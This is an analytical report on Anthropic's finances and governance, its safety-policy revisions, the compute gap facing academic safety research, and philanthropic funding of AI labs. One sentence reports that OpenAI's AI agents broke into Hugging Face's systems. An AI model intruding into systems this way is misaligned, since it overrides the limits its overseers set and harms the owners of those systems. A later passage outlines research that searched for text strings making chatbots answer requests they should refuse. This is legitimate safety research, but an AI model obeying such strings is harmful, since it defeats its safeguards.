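Anthropic may not need all this credit. It agreed to the Broadcom notes before it raised $65 billion at a valuation of just under $1 trillion, a round mentioned in The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its November IPO then raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

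### What the published totals count

Published totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend on compute range from $276 billion to $901 billion. Its first public filing, in October 2026, described many contracts but left the total blank, so journalists added up different parts of the filing. Anthropic supplied its own total a week later.

| Total | Published in 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
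| $276.2 billion | 2 November | Minimum payments to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) |
| At least $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud purchases from those three, SpaceX and smaller providers |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026–27 and $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028–31 |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | The $475 billion of cloud purchases plus chip leases |
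| Roughly $800 billion | 28 October | Compute commitments as a whole, rounded |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the smallest total, which covers money that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn's $475 billion includes SpaceX, whose contracts are worth up to $120.5 billion, and providers such as Nscale and Lambda. Adding leases brings the total to $750 billion. Leases matter because Anthropic has begun a project, Anthropic Direct, in which partners build and run data centres and Anthropic leases the chips. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

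Forlini's $542–567 billion is harder to place. Adding the SpaceX contracts and the rent for Anthropic Direct gives $788–813 billion, which is very close to Mowshowitz's $800 billion. The match could be a coincidence, though, since the $417 billion may already include some of the SpaceX capacity. (Forlini describes the $417 billion as one deal signed on 31 December 2025. It is more likely the sum of many contracts, because several of the largest known ones date from 2026.)

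Mowshowitz's figure and Anthropic's own differ by another $95 billion. Growth in Google's contract between the two filings accounts for $6.8 billion of that. Much of the rest may be contracts that a careful reader would have left out because they might never cost Anthropic anything. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be cancelled. The remaining $681.6 billion is probably the best figure for what Anthropic has firmly promised.

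According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest spread out to 2045. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's commitments. Its cash, including the money from going public, would cover a little under half of the sum due by 2030.

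Anthropic's customers have promised far less. Kahn points out that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little notice. Anthropic told investors that it must gain customers and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It has started offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts, but it still bears most of the risk. Amodei had warned about buying too much compute.

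### Who controls the company

Anthropic raised this money without giving its investors much formal control. It announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, a few days before the first Amazon deal. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their job is to help it balance profit against its public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the five classes of stock that the arrangement now relies on.

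| Stock | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| Class N | Mostly business partners such as suppliers | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| Class T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
| Class F | A company belonging to the seven founders | General matters and the other directors, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
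| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

On a board of seven, for example, the Trust would choose four directors. The founders would choose the other three, since 50.1% of the votes wins any election that needs a simple majority. Public shareholders can vote for those three, but they can't outvote the founders. Suppliers who hold Class N stock can't vote, though their shares generally convert to Class A when sold to someone unconnected with the supplier.

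The terms hardly changed as the offering approached. The main difference on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is that employees would get their stock just before the public sale instead of when it is completed. The founders' Class F share carries votes but no claim on profits, so they can keep control even after giving away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. Fortune reported that this control ends if fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 days.

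The Trust formally has more power than the founders. They can't outvote it when it elects a majority of the board, and that majority can replace the chief executive or stop the release of a model. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Anthropic had adopted a similar rule in 2023, which allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

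Employees would therefore decide a serious dispute. OpenAI's staff helped Altman return in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, which Rijo says they lose if they join a competitor. They know the company's safety work better than public shareholders do. They also own stock or hope to, and many would lose a lot of money if the Trust stopped a profitable model.

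Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Even a Trust full of safety experts would have to work through directors, who would inherit $70.7 billion of commitments for the year. The Trust also can't count on the kind of official help that OpenAI's nonprofit had in 2025, because Anthropic was never a charity and so no attorney general has the same duty to defend its mission.

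Anthropic's stock structure protects it from the kind of control that Musk wanted over OpenAI, because suppliers and Gulf funds that invest get shares without votes. But they can still refuse credit, delay chips or stay out of the next funding round.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic had planned in "Core views on AI safety" to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It did so in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with stricter protections for more dangerous models. ASL-3, for example, covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. If a model reached a level before the protections required for it were ready, Anthropic would pause training of more powerful models.

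Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. If cost and competition explain the revisions, we would expect them mostly to loosen rules that would slow Anthropic down, and Anthropic to cite competition as one of its reasons. If the revisions were only technical fixes, we would expect them to make the policy stricter in some places and looser in others.

The October 2024 revision fits both explanations. Anthropic set out more clearly which abilities would trigger which protections, but also raised the maximum time between rounds of testing from three months to six. It added that it might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without adequate protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. That clause is about competition, though Anthropic had not yet used it.

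In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated attackers among its own staff. About a week later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The timing suggests that the old standard would have been hard to meet by the release date. But the change also had a technical reason, since protecting a model from the people who work on it every day is much harder than keeping outsiders away. Anthropic also applied ASL-3 before it was certain the model required it.

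In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's other reasons were that tests had proved poor at showing whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little, and no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it led the race and judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

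In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as a public plan for some of its highest-priority goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Making the goals public puts some pressure on the company to meet them, but missing one doesn't stop a training run.

Competition clearly explains a good part of the 2026 change, because Anthropic gave it as a reason. The compute bills can't explain it as directly, because the Broadcom notes, the SpaceX contracts and the leases for Anthropic Direct all came after February. Anthropic's leaders may well have expected such bills, but they abandoned the promise before signing most of the known contracts.

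Anthropic's computing bills have made it much harder to stop training frontier models. In 2023, a three-month halt to all computing would have wasted about $110 million. Under the commitments for the coming year, it would waste almost $18 billion. A pause in training alone would waste less, because Anthropic could keep serving customers and use the idle chips for safety research. But customers might leave for a competitor with a newer model, and Anthropic would still owe its suppliers.

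Anthropic may soon face its next hard decision. Rijo reported that in early November the company warned investors it might soon meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 10 November it told them it had met the definition, based on the models it expected to build. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will allow outside evaluators to work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

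### Influence over safety, or a competitor with bills to pay

Anthropic's defenders argue that money gave the company influence over how the whole industry handles safety. OpenAI published a similar framework three months after the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments to publish such policies. Competitors would probably have given the same document less attention if it had come from a lab two years behind them. Frontier models also let Anthropic's researchers try Constitutional AI and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, on systems that people use.

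Companies that copied Anthropic's promises can also copy its retreat from them. They now have a good excuse, because the company best known for caution has concluded that it can't stop unless others do too.

Critics see Anthropic as an ordinary competitor whose commitments leave it little choice. Mowshowitz, who is broadly sympathetic to the company, thinks its core business plan is now to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. In 2023 Anthropic gave this same feedback loop as one reason advanced AI might arrive dangerously fast. Mowshowitz adds that the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may be partly because lawyers write a prospectus to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits.

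Anthropic has sometimes given up money even after its bills became so large. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it to selected organisations that could fix them. A company that cared only about revenue would be very unlikely to refuse the Pentagon. The Mythos decision is weaker evidence, since Anthropic was short of compute that spring and might have struggled to serve the model to everyone anyway.

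## University groups: from near parity with industry to borrowed compute

Anthropic's founders thought safety research needed frontier models, and they raised billions of dollars to train them. University researchers could not do that. When some of the best-known academic safety groups formed in the mid-2010s, they did not seem to need that much money, because a professor with one good machine could run much the same experiments as Google.

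In June and July 2017 emails that OpenAI published, Sutskever wrote that university groups had stayed near parity with industry because a bigger cluster could not make a single experiment run faster. Until that changed, a model that took ten days to train at Google took about ten days at a university. He credited 95% of progress to big, fast experiments, and thought that breakthroughs had always come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments.

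Parity ended because software and networks improved, not because chips became more expensive. Facebook had just shown that 256 GPUs on a specially built network could train an image classifier almost 256 times as fast as one GPU. A university with a single eight-GPU machine would need 320 days to do what that cluster could do in ten. The university could still buy the same chips, but to keep up it needed dozens of machines and engineers who knew how to connect them.

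### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in August 2016, ten months before the first of those emails. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, led it, and its other investigators worked at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year.

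CHAI planned to study how a machine could learn what people want. One method was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Other topics included goals that people can define only partly, such as "health", and how to allow for human inconsistency. Researchers could make progress on all of this with mathematics and small simulated worlds. Open Philanthropy's description of the grant does not mention computing hardware. It describes the grant as a way to build a field, by giving researchers a place to work on safety and making the subject respectable.

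Russell also had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. In the same year, the trust gave £10 million over ten years to a Cambridge-led centre on the future of intelligence, another academic group with a budget like CHAI's.

CHAI's five-year grant averaged $1.1 million a year, several times the estimated cost of a frontier training run in 2016. That estimate, about $190,000, is projected back from Grok 4 by assuming that costs grew 2.4 times a year. By 2020 the whole grant would barely have covered the price of renting compute for GPT-3's final training run. GPT-4's amortised cost was nearly six times the $7 million a year that Russell hoped to reach.

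CHAI's founders seem to have assumed that academics would be able to test their ideas on the systems that mattered. But their plan hardly depended on the price of training, and limited computing power was not the reason for Russell's interest in how machines should learn human goals, so it would be too strong to say that they made a bad forecast.

### Measuring the gap

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examines who publishes at the main AI conferences, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It treats AlexNet's victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest as the moment when GPUs suddenly became important, and uses conferences outside AI to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without that change.

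Ahmed and Wahed estimate that large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201–300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301–500 published 5 fewer. The gap therefore also divided universities from one another, and Berkeley was among those that gained. The method cannot fully isolate the effect of compute, because firms also had better data and were hiring professors. The paper cites a count of 180 academics who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018.

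Top universities kept publishing but stopped training the largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) looked at 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, the share produced by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one.

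These figures cover finished models and don't measure what a researcher with a few GPUs could train by trying hard. To investigate that, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. The sample is small, and the survey spread through social media and academic chat groups, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

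The same team then estimated how long it would take to train well-known models on such hardware. They timed a few training steps for nearly 3,000 combinations of model, chips and settings, and multiplied by the number of steps in a full run. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, had originally taken 64 GPUs three days. Four A100s, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2020, could train it in 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best ones. This was good news for academics, but only for small models. The 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia would take the same four chips 170 days. Running at half their rated speed, the chips would need about 16 years to perform the calculations used to train GPT-3, even if the model fitted in their memory.

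More recent figures look much the same for academics, while the frontier has moved on. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia, plus five collaborations. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other applications build. The median paper used four GPUs. (The true figure may be higher. Only about one paper in six gave a number, and when the team asked first authors, 46% said they had used more GPUs than their paper stated.)

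Some universities have far more compute. Harvard's Kempner Institute has about 1,100 GPUs, and the university may spend roughly $25 million on a second cluster of similar size, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). At its latest rate, Anthropic spends $25 million on compute in five or six hours.

Research money is also becoming more concentrated. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that spending at US computing departments near the top of the range rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, but hardly changed at those in the bottom quarter. Over the same period, the share of proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded fell from 26% to 19%.

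### Public machines, donated clusters and company credits

The main American response is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. Government agencies and companies contribute computing time, data and models, and researchers apply to use them. NSF counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. The first 35 projects included work on the safety and security of language models, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*.

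NSF is now making the programme permanent. Bruch (2026) reports that NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. At $7 million a year, the award would not buy many chips, but it pays for coordination, training and a website where researchers apply.

Companies donate computing time or access to models to NAIRR. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) describes the cloud company's offer of a million hours on H100s, the chip that succeeded the A100. Divided evenly among 800 projects, that would be 1,250 hours each, or about 13 days on four GPUs. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* lists access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the contributions. Credits for a company's model let researchers question it and score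 its answers, but generally not examine its internal workings. The company also chooses what to offer the researchers checking its work.

Britain has concentrated on a few large machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 chips of roughly the H100's class, and researchers can also apply for time on a second machine, Zenith, in Cambridge. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises a government-commissioned evaluation that found 43 universities had run 414 projects on Isambard-AI and Zenith's predecessor, Dawn. Capacity was sufficient at first, but the evaluators saw signs that it was starting to limit demand as the government also gave time to start-ups.

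In continental Europe, the EU lends time on supercomputers through its EuroHPC programme. A Swiss respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues that the country's universities would soon share H100s, and the team confirmed that there would be 10,000 of them. In 2022, two years after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the volunteer project BigScience used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, though it needed hundreds of collaborators to do so.

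Two other resources are closer to what safety researchers need. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, lets academics use its own cluster, which started with 256 A100 GPUs. Applicants don't have to compete with climate scientists or start-ups for time on it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University runs with NSF money, hosts large open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on shared hardware. Researchers send it code that reads or changes a model's internal calculations, so they can study models far too large for their own machines.

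British awards are the easiest to compare with a frontier run because their size is public. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours per project, for use within three months. A larger scheme (UKRI, 2025), which closed to applications in January 2026, offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months.

We estimate the frontier run's GPU-hours from Grok 4's cost of $500 million. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000. With a server and network included, the amortisation formula gives roughly $2 per chip-hour, so Grok 4 cost the equivalent of about 250 million GPU-hours. The table doesn't adjust for differences between chips, so it overstates the relative compute of groups with older ones.

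| Resource | GPU-hours | GPUs running non-stop | Share of a Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical academic in 2024, for one week | 670 | 4 | 1/370,000 |
| Standard British award | 10,000 | 5 for three months | 1/25,000 |
| Largest award in the bigger British scheme | 150,000 | 34 for six months | 1/1,700 |
| Voltage Park's whole donation | 1 million | 114 for a year | 1/250 |
| Harvard's Kempner cluster for a year | 9.6 million | 1,100 | 1/26 |
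| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 48 million | 5,448 | 1/5 |

A standard British award therefore gives a researcher about as many GPUs as a typical academic already had, but for three months instead of a few days. The extra time makes a real difference to a doctoral student, but the award is still far too small for frontier training, since even the whole of Isambard-AI would need more than five years for one run like Grok 4's. With no other users, the machine could repeat GPT-4's final run in about three and a half months, assuming the run took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

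Shared machines have not removed the differences between universities either. Allen and Taufer found that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up 71% of users of older national computing resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time.

### What academics study instead

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a desktop graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Standard training methods also store a gradient and running averages for each parameter, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes. Training also has to process trillions of tokens, while an experiment on a finished model may need only a few million.

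So academics had a good reason to work on models that companies had already trained. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Meta's open-weight Llama models later took over that role, and were the most commonly used models in the papers Hao and colleagues examined. Only 13% of those papers dealt with pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. About 36% adapted a finished model, and 49% studied how models behave or perform when they are run.

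Safety research fits this pattern well. Interpretability researchers can work on any model whose parameters they have. Evaluators write tests and run them, often through a company's paid service. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, lets researchers deliberately give a small model an unwanted behavior and check whether a safety method removes it. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 57% of academics used their GPUs for model analysis and only 17% for pre-training, always of models with fewer than a billion parameters.

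None of these studies followed safety groups separately, so it is hard to say how much cost changed their work. Even with unlimited GPUs, a safety researcher would probably have moved from small simulated worlds to language models such as Llama, because language models became the most capable systems and the ones people worried about. But that researcher might have kept training models rather than switching to analysing them.

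### How much safety research lost

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that the public lost independent scrutiny. A company has reasons not to publish flaws in its own product, and its researchers can lose their jobs for doing so. Google reportedly dismissed an employee over a paper on the risks of large language models. Academics are also more open with their methods. In a small sample of 94 papers that presented new models, purely academic teams had an estimated 81% chance of releasing their code, compared with 49% for purely industrial teams.

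Scrutiny also becomes harder when companies disclose less. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

Some scientific questions need new training runs, and they are answered slowly when few people can afford those runs. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that links images to text. CLIP performed very well, and researchers credited the formula it used to score matches during training. It took about three years for controlled experiments to show that the formula deserved less credit. A similar mistake about why a safety method works could be much more serious.

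However, a lot of useful safety research never needed a frontier training run. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, searched for strings of text that make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse. They ran the search on small open-weight models, and many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though rarely on Claude. Kolter now chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee.

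More compute doesn't reliably produce better research. Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between the number of GPUs behind a paper and its citations, although the link was stronger for total computing power. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for papers at leading language-technology conferences. Citations are a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer, but these results are some evidence against the idea that an academic with only four GPUs can't do influential work.

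The two sides are partly addressing different questions. A researcher needs the model and a modest amount of compute to find out what a finished model does or to look for a dangerous ability inside it. Finding out why training produced that ability requires changing the training and running it again. Academics can do this with small models, but they cannot check whether the answer still holds at the frontier. That check matters a great deal if Anthropic's founders were right that the most serious problems appear only in very capable systems.

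For most academic safety work, then, access to models has probably mattered more than the ability to train them. Open-weight models have made the loss much smaller than it looks from the table, especially since small models gain frontier abilities within about a year. But academics depend on companies to release weights, and companies do so when it suits their business. In 2025, the most common way to release a notable model was through a paid service that keeps the weights private.

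Companies drew people out of universities with much higher salaries as well as more compute. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society could lose the expertise to govern AI as professors and students leave. Giving every department a large cluster would remove one reason to leave, but it would not close the pay gap.

A better forecast in 2016 might have led academics to press earlier for public computing and guaranteed access to companies' models, though Berkeley still could not have paid to train GPT-4. Ahmed and Wahed were already citing calls for a national research cloud in 2020, but the NAIRR pilot did not start until 2024. The cost of a frontier training run, growing 2.4-fold a year, rose about 33-fold over those four years.

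## Philanthropic funders: from grants to labs to wealth that comes from labs

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which had paid to launch CHAI, recommended a much larger grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. The money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who were giving away most of their fortune on Open Philanthropy's advice. At the time, a donor could still pay for a large part of a leading lab.

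### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In its public explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, and less from the research the money would pay for. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and agreed to oversee its safety and governance work with another director. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on sharing AI widely, because it thought labs might one day need to keep some results secret. Karnofsky later described the seat as a chance to help with governance at a crucial early time. (Open Philanthropy also disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI.)

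OpenAI does not seem to have been desperate for the money, and Altman reportedly offered the board seat more as an invitation to take part than as something for sale. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), Hoffman argued that if the grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else. Hoffman thought it wanted a respected funder to vouch for it as a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes a grant an eighth as large, $3.75 million over three years, to the nonprofit of that name, which studies how to align AI with human goals.

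Open Philanthropy's grant made up about 22% of the roughly $135 million that donors eventually gave OpenAI, though it looked small next to the $1 billion the founders had announced. Brockman later testified that compute cost OpenAI roughly $30 million in 2017, three times the grant's yearly instalment. OpenAI's tax return for that year lists only $7.9 million for cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so he may have been thinking of the whole budget. If so, the instalment covered nearly a third of OpenAI's spending that year.

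### What the same leverage would cost later

OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, the whole $30 million would last a little over five hours, and a yearly instalment of $10 million would cover 0.02% of the bill.

If the bill grew steadily from $30 million to $50 billion, a donor who wanted to keep giving a third of Brockman's figure each year would have had to increase the gift 2.3-fold annually, to about $50 million in 2019, $270 million in 2021, $1.4 billion in 2023 and nearly $17 billion in 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. That averages about $650 million a year, and covering a third of OpenAI's bill would have taken all of it by around 2022.

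A donor's leverage comes mostly from being able to stop giving. Losing a third of its budget would force a lab to cut staff or find another backer quickly, but losing 0.02% would hardly affect it.

The board seat kept its value for longer. When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in 2019, the nonprofit's board controlled it, and Microsoft invested $1 billion without getting a seat on that board. Karnofsky had a vote there for about a thirtieth of that amount. But he left in 2021. By one account, he made room for safety concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. It is hard to tell what his vote achieved, because nobody can say what they would have done without him.

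Karnofsky has acknowledged that some people think OpenAI did more harm than good because it sped up AI and excitement about it. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, since it leaves less time to prepare. If those critics are right, the grant may have done harm even though it bought influence.

### Paying for people, research groups and policy

Most of Open Philanthropy's later AI grants went to work whose price does not rise with the cost of training. Salaries increase by far less than 2.3-fold a year. In September 2025 it recommended $28.7 million over three years to FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, to expand its technical team, according to a grant record copied by the Longterm Wiki (2026). The OpenAI grant was for almost the same amount over the same length of time, but a grant of that size still pays for a whole research programme at FAR.AI.

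*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked Redwood to be one of two outside investigators. A donor could hardly get a look inside OpenAI today by giving the company $36 million. Coefficient's grant to Redwood helped create a group with the skills to be asked, although OpenAI still decided whom to ask.

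The policy grants are smaller. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance lists typical awards of $200,000 to $2 million a year over one or two years for work on law, policy and international coordination. Coefficient also offers *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, which help bring people into the field.

Funders also pay for grantees' compute. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research and listed compute and paid access to companies' models among the costs it would cover. At roughly $2 per chip-hour, $1 million rents 57 H100s for a year, about fourteen times as many chips as a typical academic had in 2024. That is plenty for fine-tuning or for interpretability work on open-weight models, but $1 million is 0.2% of the cost of Grok 4's final training run.

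### Buying a stake in Anthropic

Donors could also invest in a lab. The company may listen to its investors, and a stake gains value as the company grows instead of running out like a grant.

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. He had earlier invested in DeepMind, partly so that its backers would include someone worried about the risks of AI. He was never fully comfortable with investing in AI companies this way. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that Anthropic cared more about safety than other AI companies, but that he was not sure it or anyone else should be working on something so dangerous.

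Moskovitz also invested early and became a nonvoting board observer. He told *The New York Times* in November 2026, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing" (quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). In early 2025 the couple moved their shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

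The size of the stake is not public either. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic who posts on X, claims that it was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Those figures are unconfirmed but plausible. Anthropic's valuation was about $60 billion at the first date and just under $1 trillion at the second, so both figures imply a stake of about 0.8%. A stake of that size would be worth about $11 billion at the price of Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO).

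The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested far more in Anthropic, about $500 million in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. FTX's charitable Future Fund said it aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and AI was one of its main concerns. But the Anthropic shares belonged to FTX's sister trading firm, and Amodei later said they carried no voting rights.

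FTX collapsed that November. In 2024 the people winding it up sold its stake in Anthropic, about 8% of the company, in two parts for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers and other creditors. The largest buyer was an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government, more than a year before Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek Gulf money. Even if later funding rounds had halved the stake, it would have been worth around $60 billion at the IPO.

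The stakes produced a great deal of wealth but little formal control. FTX had no vote, and Moskovitz, as an observer, could speak to the board but not vote.

### The wealth coming out of the labs

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. The value of that promise depends on Anthropic's share price and has risen more than fivefold in a year. The first row below applies the pledge to a Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, reported by Fortune (2026). The other rows come from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026), and Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The last row is calculated from the founders' 1.69 billion shares.

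| Date in 2026 | Price used | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| January | Company valued at $183 billion | $21 billion |
| March | Company valued at $380 billion | $38 billion |
| October | Last private price, about $59 a share | $79 billion |
| 18 November | IPO price, $83 a share | $112 billion |
| 23 November | Closing price, $87.64 a share | $118 billion |

In an essay that January, Amodei said the pledges were meant to stop wealth from becoming so concentrated that it would "break society". However, Anthropic told investors that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. They agreed not to sell their shares for up to a year after the IPO, although some shares could be released after about 180 days.

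Other Anthropic money is somewhat more certain. In October the company put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions possible uses including large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups such as workers who lose out to AI. Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, according to a TechCrunch estimate reported by Canelakes, and Anthropic's matching gifts would add $53 billion. At the 23 November price, the fund, pledges and match came to about $144 billion, nearly a quarter of what Americans gave to charity in 2025.

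None of this gives charities much say over Anthropic. The company matches employees' gifts with Class N stock, which generally has no vote. Its Public Benefit Fund is a wholly owned ordinary company rather than a charity, so the fund can switch easily between kinds of giving but has no independent trustees. Sataua explains that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders cast their 50.1% of the votes.

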